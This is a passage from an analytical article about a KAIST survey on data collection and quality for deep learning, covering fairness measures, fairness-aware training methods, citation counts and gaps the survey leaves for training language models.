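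Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1), in each group. The model predicts a new crime for one of the two white people and for both black people, so the rates are 1/2 and 1.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same rate of positive predictions among people with the same outcome. The rate is 1 in both groups for those who committed a new crime, but for those who did not, it is 0 for the white person and 1 for the black person, so the predictions don't satisfy equalized odds.

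Predictive parity compares, for each group, how often a positive prediction is correct, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1). The one positive prediction for white people is correct, as is one of the two for black people, so the values are 1 and 1/2.

The model fails all three. The published article and the third arXiv version both define the sensitive attribute Z so that Z = 0 means black, but compute every figure as if Z = 0 meant white. The figures were correct in the first version, which defined Z = 0 as white. The mistake swaps the groups but does not affect the finding of unfairness, because the values differ between the groups either way.

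The survey also covers individual and causal fairness, which don't compare group averages. Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people, but leaves open how to measure similarity. Causal fairness is used to examine which influences a prediction reflects, based on a diagram of what influences what, such as one linking race to zip code and zip code to crime.

### Can a model satisfy more than one measure?

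Whang and colleagues state that no two of the three criteria can be fully satisfied together, but their own example shows that this is too strong. In the example, half of the people in each group committed a new crime. A model that predicted all four outcomes correctly would meet all three criteria. Its positive rate would be 1/2 in each group, it would satisfy equalized odds because it made no mistakes, and its positive predictions would always be correct.

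The statement needs conditions. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. Let t be the share of these for whom the model predicts 1, and f the share of the others for whom it does. Then

positive rate = pt + (1 − p)f

share of positive predictions that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Equalized odds means that the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are the same in both groups. Suppose t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The model then gives positive predictions to 50% of one group and 32% of the other, which violates demographic parity. Those predictions are correct 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, which violates predictive parity. Both differences arise because the groups have different base rates.

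The conflict therefore arises when base rates differ and the model does better than guessing but makes mistakes. Even then, the result holds only for a stricter form of predictive parity than the survey defines, which also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable in both groups. A model that never makes a false positive prediction (f = 0) can satisfy both equalized odds and the survey's version of predictive parity, even with unequal base rates, because all its positive predictions are correct. In practice, base rates often differ and models make mistakes, so a team usually has to choose which measure matters most.

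### Reducing unfairness

Removing race from the data does not work well, because a model can infer it from other features such as zip code. The survey divides the better methods by whether they act before, during or after training.

Before training, a team can collect more data where the model is weakest. Slice Tuner, by Tae and Whang, splits the data into slices, such as regions, estimates how the model's error on each slice falls as examples are added, and uses those estimates to divide a fixed budget among the slices. Suppose error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in a slice. If one slice has 10,000 examples and an error of 1%, and another has 100 examples and an error of 10%, adding 300 examples to the large slice barely changes its error, but adding them to the small slice halves its error to 5%. Because the estimates are uncertain, and data for one slice can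 affect the error on another, Slice Tuner updates them as it collects data. It aims for similar error rates across slices, which is a different goal from the three measures above.

During training, FairBatch changes the mix of examples in each batch. If a small group makes up 10 of every 100 examples and the current model is unfair to it, FairBatch might raise that to 20 in the next batches. A team only has to change how it draws batches, whereas many other methods require a new loss function or a second network. But FairBatch uses the same few people's examples more often, including any with wrong labels, and adds no information about the group.

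After training, a team can only adjust the predictions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how to achieve equalized odds this way. For each person, the system chooses at random whether to follow the model's prediction, reverse it, answer yes or answer no, with probabilities fixed for each group. Each set of probabilities gives a false positive rate f and a true positive rate t. On a graph, the possible pairs (f, t) for a group fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and the pairs for the original model and its reverse. The method picks the pair with the lowest expected error that lies in both groups' parallelograms.

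Equalized odds would reduce the perceptron's accuracy for white people from 100% to 50% and leave it at 50% for black people. For white people, f = 0 and t = 1, so every pair is possible. For black people, the model always predicts a new crime, so f = t = 1 and the parallelogram shrinks to the line f = t. Equalized odds requires the same pair for both groups, so both must be on that line, where predictions are unrelated to what people do.

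The perceptron's totals contain more information than its yes-or-no predictions. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 only for black people would make all four predictions correct. Either adjustment requires knowing each person's race at prediction time.

Roh and Whang developed FairBatch with two other researchers. Whang and colleagues do not say in the text that FairBatch, Slice Tuner and SELFIE are their own work, though the reference list shows it. They credit Slice Tuner and FairBatch with improvements but give no figures, so readers need the original papers to judge how large the gains are.

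### When removing errors makes a model less fair

Discarding high-loss examples can harm small groups because a model that has seen few examples from a group tends to have high losses on that group, even when the labels are correct. Suppose a dataset has 900 examples from a large group and 100 from a small one, with 10% of the labels wrong in each. Dropping the 100 highest-loss examples would ideally remove 90 from the large group and 10 from the small one. If it removes 50 from each, the small group loses half its examples, at least 40 of them correctly labeled, and its share of the data falls from 10% to 5.6%. At least 40 wrong labels remain in the large group.

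If a dataset does not record who belongs to which group, some fairness methods, such as distributionally robust optimization, give more weight to the examples with the highest loss, since these may come from a neglected group. Co-teaching would discard the same examples because their labels may be wrong, and the loss alone is not enough to determine which approach is right.

FR-Train, also by Roh, Whang and two others, resolves this with a small extra set of clean examples, which crowd workers can help to build. It trains a classifier against two other networks. One learns to guess the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions, and the other learns to distinguish the classifier's output from the clean data. The classifier learns to make both fail. If the first does no better than chance, the predictions are unrelated to the sensitive attribute, which is demographic parity. If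 the second also fails, the predictions resemble clean labels.

Whang and colleagues say FR-Train prevents poisoning from worsening the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, but they report no figures. Networks that train against each other may also fail to reach a stable solution, as the survey notes of a related method. A later method by the same four researchers selects training examples for both correctness and fairness, and needs neither clean data nor changes to the model. In the dataset of 1,000, such a method could limit how many examples it drops from the small group. Choosing the right limit is difficult if the small group's labels are also less reliable, because keeping more of its examples then keeps more errors.

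## How widely was it cited, and how has it aged?

Researchers in several fields have cited the survey by Whang and colleagues, but citation counts differ widely. A copy of KAIST's repository page from 21 September 2025 showed 59 citations in Web of Science, while an aggregator site showed 241 in June of that year. The KAIST page also showed zero citations in Scopus, a similar index, almost certainly because it was receiving no Scopus data.

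Differences in coverage probably explain most of the gap. Web of Science counts citations from a selected set of journals, books and conference proceedings, while broader indexes such as Google Scholar also count preprints and theses. A database that covers only a few venues and excludes self-citations lists four papers citing the 2020 tutorial by Whang and Lee. Indexes can also match references to the wrong work. The main titles of the tutorial and the survey differ by one word, and an early citation gives the survey's pages as 1–23 instead of 791–813. The count of 59 is a reliable minimum. The 241 comes from a secondary source and is only a rough guide.

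### Who cites it

Papers well outside database research cite the survey. *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* (2023) is about involving teachers and students in specifying datasets for education. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) is about growing test sets to refine a language model's behaviour. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) reports a European survey on data quality under EU rules.

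Other citing papers are closer to the survey's subject. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) defines 29 dimensions of data quality, and *Towards Modeling Data Quality and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2024) is about how data quality affects results. *CaDO* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that repair and generate datasets. It also cites HoloClean, ActiveClean and Co-teaching, which the KAIST survey explains. This overlap is consistent with the survey serving its purpose as a starting point for further reading, but specialists in data cleaning would know these methods anyway.

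Some papers cite the group's work only for a general point. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) credits Whang and Lee, apparently for the 2020 tutorial, with showing that data collection, labeling and quality assurance are "first-order engineering problems" in deep learning. The credit is a little generous, because the tutorial reviewed other people's research and did not measure how much these problems matter.

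No survey of AI alignment or safety is known to cite the KAIST survey. The closest known link is *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey that cites Roh and colleagues' 2018 survey on data collection.

### Other ways to divide the subject

In March 2023, two months after the KAIST survey appeared in the journal, Daochen Zha and colleagues posted a rival survey, *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence: A Survey*, which ACM Computing Surveys published in 2025. *Data Quality Assessment* and *Towards Modeling Data Quality* cite both surveys, while *Reshaping the SDLC* treats Zha and colleagues' as the survey of the data-centric movement. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) covers data for large language models.

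| Survey | Main divisions |
|---|---|
| Whang and colleagues | Collection; validation, cleaning and integration; robust training; fair training |
| Zha and colleagues | Developing training data; developing inference data; maintaining data |
| *LLM × DATA* | Processing, storing and serving data for language models; using those models to manage data |

The KAIST survey has no category for inference data, which is the data a model receives after training, including test sets and language model prompts. This omission matters more now than in 2021 because a team can often change what a language model does by rewriting the prompt, without any training.

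The KAIST survey gives far more space to robust and fair training, which doesn't fit well with its subtitle, "A Data-Centric AI Perspective." Whang and colleagues write that the main goal of data-centric AI "is not to improve the model training algorithm" but to improve the data. Co-teaching and FR-Train both change the training algorithm, and adjusting predictions after training changes neither the algorithm nor the data. By that definition, much of the second half of the survey is not data-centric. It is still useful to someone who has to work with flawed data, and a few of its methods, such as Slice Tuner, fit the definition well.

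### What language models need that the survey lacks

Whang and colleagues revised the article on 8 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing only partly explains why the survey doesn't discuss text data. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), the usual way of preparing training text dates from GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web data.

Later models use far more text. Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 12 billion here, so Qwen's developers used 3,000 times as much. At that scale, collecting and filtering text becomes one of the main costs of building a model, and people can inspect only a tiny sample of the text.

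The first gap in the survey is therefore filtering and deduplication. Web pages contain advertising, spam and many near-copies of the same text. Comparing every pair among a billion documents would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so developers use a shortcut called locality-sensitive hashing. Let J be the overlap between two documents, measured as the number of short word sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. The program gives each document a list of numbers, computed so that any one number matches between two documents with probability J. It divides the list into b groups of r numbers and compares two documents only if at least one whole group matches. The probability of that is

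1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 groups of 5 numbers, the program has a 99.96% chance of comparing two documents that overlap by 80%, but only about a 5% chance of comparing two that overlap by 30%. The survey mentions locality-sensitive hashing as a way to find tables that can be joined. The technique carried over to language models, but the survey doesn't mention that it can remove duplicates.

A second gap is the choice of mixture, meaning how much of the training text should be code, scientific papers, conversation and so on. The training loss becomes a weighted sum over these sources,

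w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ,

where the weights add up to 1 and the developers have to choose them. If they want code to make up 20% of a trillion training tokens but have only 50 billion tokens of code, the model will see each piece of code four times on average. According to *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), too little diversity can produce a model that does well in specific domains and poorly on tasks that cross them. The closest method in the survey is Slice Tuner, which also estimates where extra data would help most. But Slice Tuner divides a budget within one task, where error rates are comparable. There is no obvious exchange rate between writing better code and writing better Spanish.

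The survey also lacks preference data, which developers use to train a language model to give answers people like. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A common method gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If 60% of people prefer A, the scores should differ by about 0.4. A majority vote, the survey's remedy for unreliable labels, would record that A won but not that 40% disagreed. Whang and colleagues call disagreement a labeling error even when the task is subjective, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. For preferences, there may be no single correct label.

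The last gap is model-written text that developers of language models collect by accident. The survey covers synthetic data that a team makes on purpose, but developers also pick up text from other models because, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, machine-generated content increasingly fills the internet. As in self-training, one model's mistakes can pass to the next, but here nobody has marked which examples came from a model.

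### What carries over

The survey's description of the problem has aged better than its list of methods. Whang and colleagues wrote that many real datasets are small, dirty, biased and even poisoned. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) compares data problems in conventional deep learning with those in language models, which include low quality, a shortage of text in fields such as medicine and law, and a lack of diversity. The 2025 experiments with 250 documents showed that poisoning also remains a threat.

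Cleaning, integration and dataset discovery all reappear in *LLM × DATA*, and language models now do some of this work. *DataFlow* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses language models to prepare data and automate the workflow. Legal rights are a newer concern. Developers of language models have trained on copyrighted books and web pages, and *Common Corpus* reports a growing number of legal challenges. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, extends data quality to cover legal provenance, synthetic data and the judgments of models. The KAIST survey describes recording provenance to help people find and understand datasets, but does not discuss whether they have the right to use them.

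### The five forecasts

Whang and colleagues ended the survey with five expectations, all about research areas converging. They gave no dates or measures of success, and some of the expectations read more like recommendations. But we can still see which way research went.

The survey called for data cleaning and robust training to keep merging. For language models, the two have largely stayed separate. *Foundations of Large Language Models* places filtering and cleaning in the data workflow, and *DataFlow* also treats data preparation as a separate task. One likely reason is that methods such as Active Bias and SELFIE assess an example using the network's predictions over many passes through the data. A language model often sees a web page only once or a few times during pretraining, so there is little history to assess it by. The survey's forecast of a merger is more accurate for small labeled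 datasets, where training for many passes is normal.

The EU's AI Act supports the second forecast, that fairness would become part of data validation, because it will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, studied the difficulties practitioners have in meeting legal standards for data quality. Practice seems to lag behind the law. *Rethinking Data Quality* describes earlier interviews with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation, who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often relied on ad hoc inspection.

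This merger is also limited because demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all depend on a model's predictions, which do not exist when a team validates its data before training. The team can check that each group has enough examples and compare how often each group has a positive label, but a dataset that passes these checks can still produce an unfair model. The checks also require knowing who belongs to which group, and Whang and colleagues note that legal restrictions sometimes prevent teams from collecting that information.

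They also expected data collection to take fairness and robustness into account. The expectation about fairness has held up fairly well, though fairness is often called diversity. *Foundations of Large Language Models* recommends including more languages and cultures to reduce the bias towards English speakers. Whang's group, the Data Intelligence Lab, worked with Amazon on DialectLLM, a framework for generating dialogue beyond Standard American English, which NeurIPS accepted in September 2026. But *Data Optimization for LLMs* still lists lack of diversity as a significant problem, and the need for trillions of tokens encourages developers to collect whatever they can and filter it later. Collecting from the open web also exposes them to data poisoning.

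The fourth forecast has the best support. Whang and colleagues expected a model's outputs and its behaviour during training to help judge the data. Developers of language models now routinely use outputs this way, usually from a model that has already finished training. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites AlpaGasus, whose developers had ChatGPT score 52,000 training examples and kept about 9,000. The model they trained on the smaller set did better than the original model. The lab has worked on both approaches. Its GradMix method uses gradients computed during training to choose which examples to mix. In December 2026, AAAI accepted another of the lab's papers, on selecting preference data to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that can occur when developers train a model to behave as intended.

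Using a model as the judge creates a new source of error. Suppose 10% of a million examples are bad, and the judge rejects 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The share of bad examples falls from 10% to about 1.2%, but a third of the 135,000 rejected examples were good. If those good examples come mostly from an unusual dialect, filtering makes the trained model worse for the people who speak it. Whang and colleagues described this same conflict between robust training and fairness. *Rethinking Data Quality* therefore includes model judgments in the data whose quality needs checking.

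Finally, "Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning" predicted that researchers would address privacy, explainability and other parts of trustworthy AI together. The lab has moved in this direction. PFGuard, which Roh co-wrote and ICLR accepted in January 2025, combines privacy and fairness safeguards in a generative model. Privacy and fairness can conflict because a common way to protect privacy is to add random noise to statistics, which distorts the figures for small groups most. An error of 5 changes a count of 1,000 by 0.5% but a count of 10 by 50%.

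Most of the lab's other recent papers appear to focus on one property at a time. DeFrame reduces biases that depend on how a question is framed, and two papers examine SHAP, a method for explaining predictions. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, a 2024 systematic review, found that deep learning papers in the wider literature also usually evaluated one or very few dimensions of data quality. Researchers have combined pairs of goals but are still some way from treating all of them together.

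### Criticism of the data-centric approach

No published criticism of the KAIST survey itself is known, but the data-centric approach has attracted some. *A review of data abstraction* says the approach lacks a general, well-established method for using data quality to improve machine learning. The KAIST survey partly supports this criticism. It describes TARS, a system that estimates how much correcting a doubtful label from a crowd worker would improve a model, but it offers no general method that also covers other kinds of repair.

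One reply is that no general method should be expected, because the same change can help one task and harm another. Cleaning text for language models, for example, had mixed results. *Rethinking Data Quality* proposes the more modest goal of producing evidence that data is fit for the particular claim a team wants to make about its system. This is more realistic than a single quality score, but it requires every team to gather its own evidence.

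A broader objection is that data alone does not explain recent progress. *Data Optimization for LLMs* attributes the success of language models to better architectures and learning algorithms, very large and high-quality datasets, and efficient computing infrastructure. Developers improved all three at once, so this success does not show that data matters more than the model.

Supporters have better evidence from specialised fields. *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence* cites a systematic review of AI in drug discovery, in which gains credited to a model's architecture often disappeared once researchers removed known flaws from the training data. In another case, fixing problems with the data and with how it represented molecules let fairly simple methods rival deep networks. These are small, expert datasets, much like those in the factories where Ng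 first made the case for data-centric AI.
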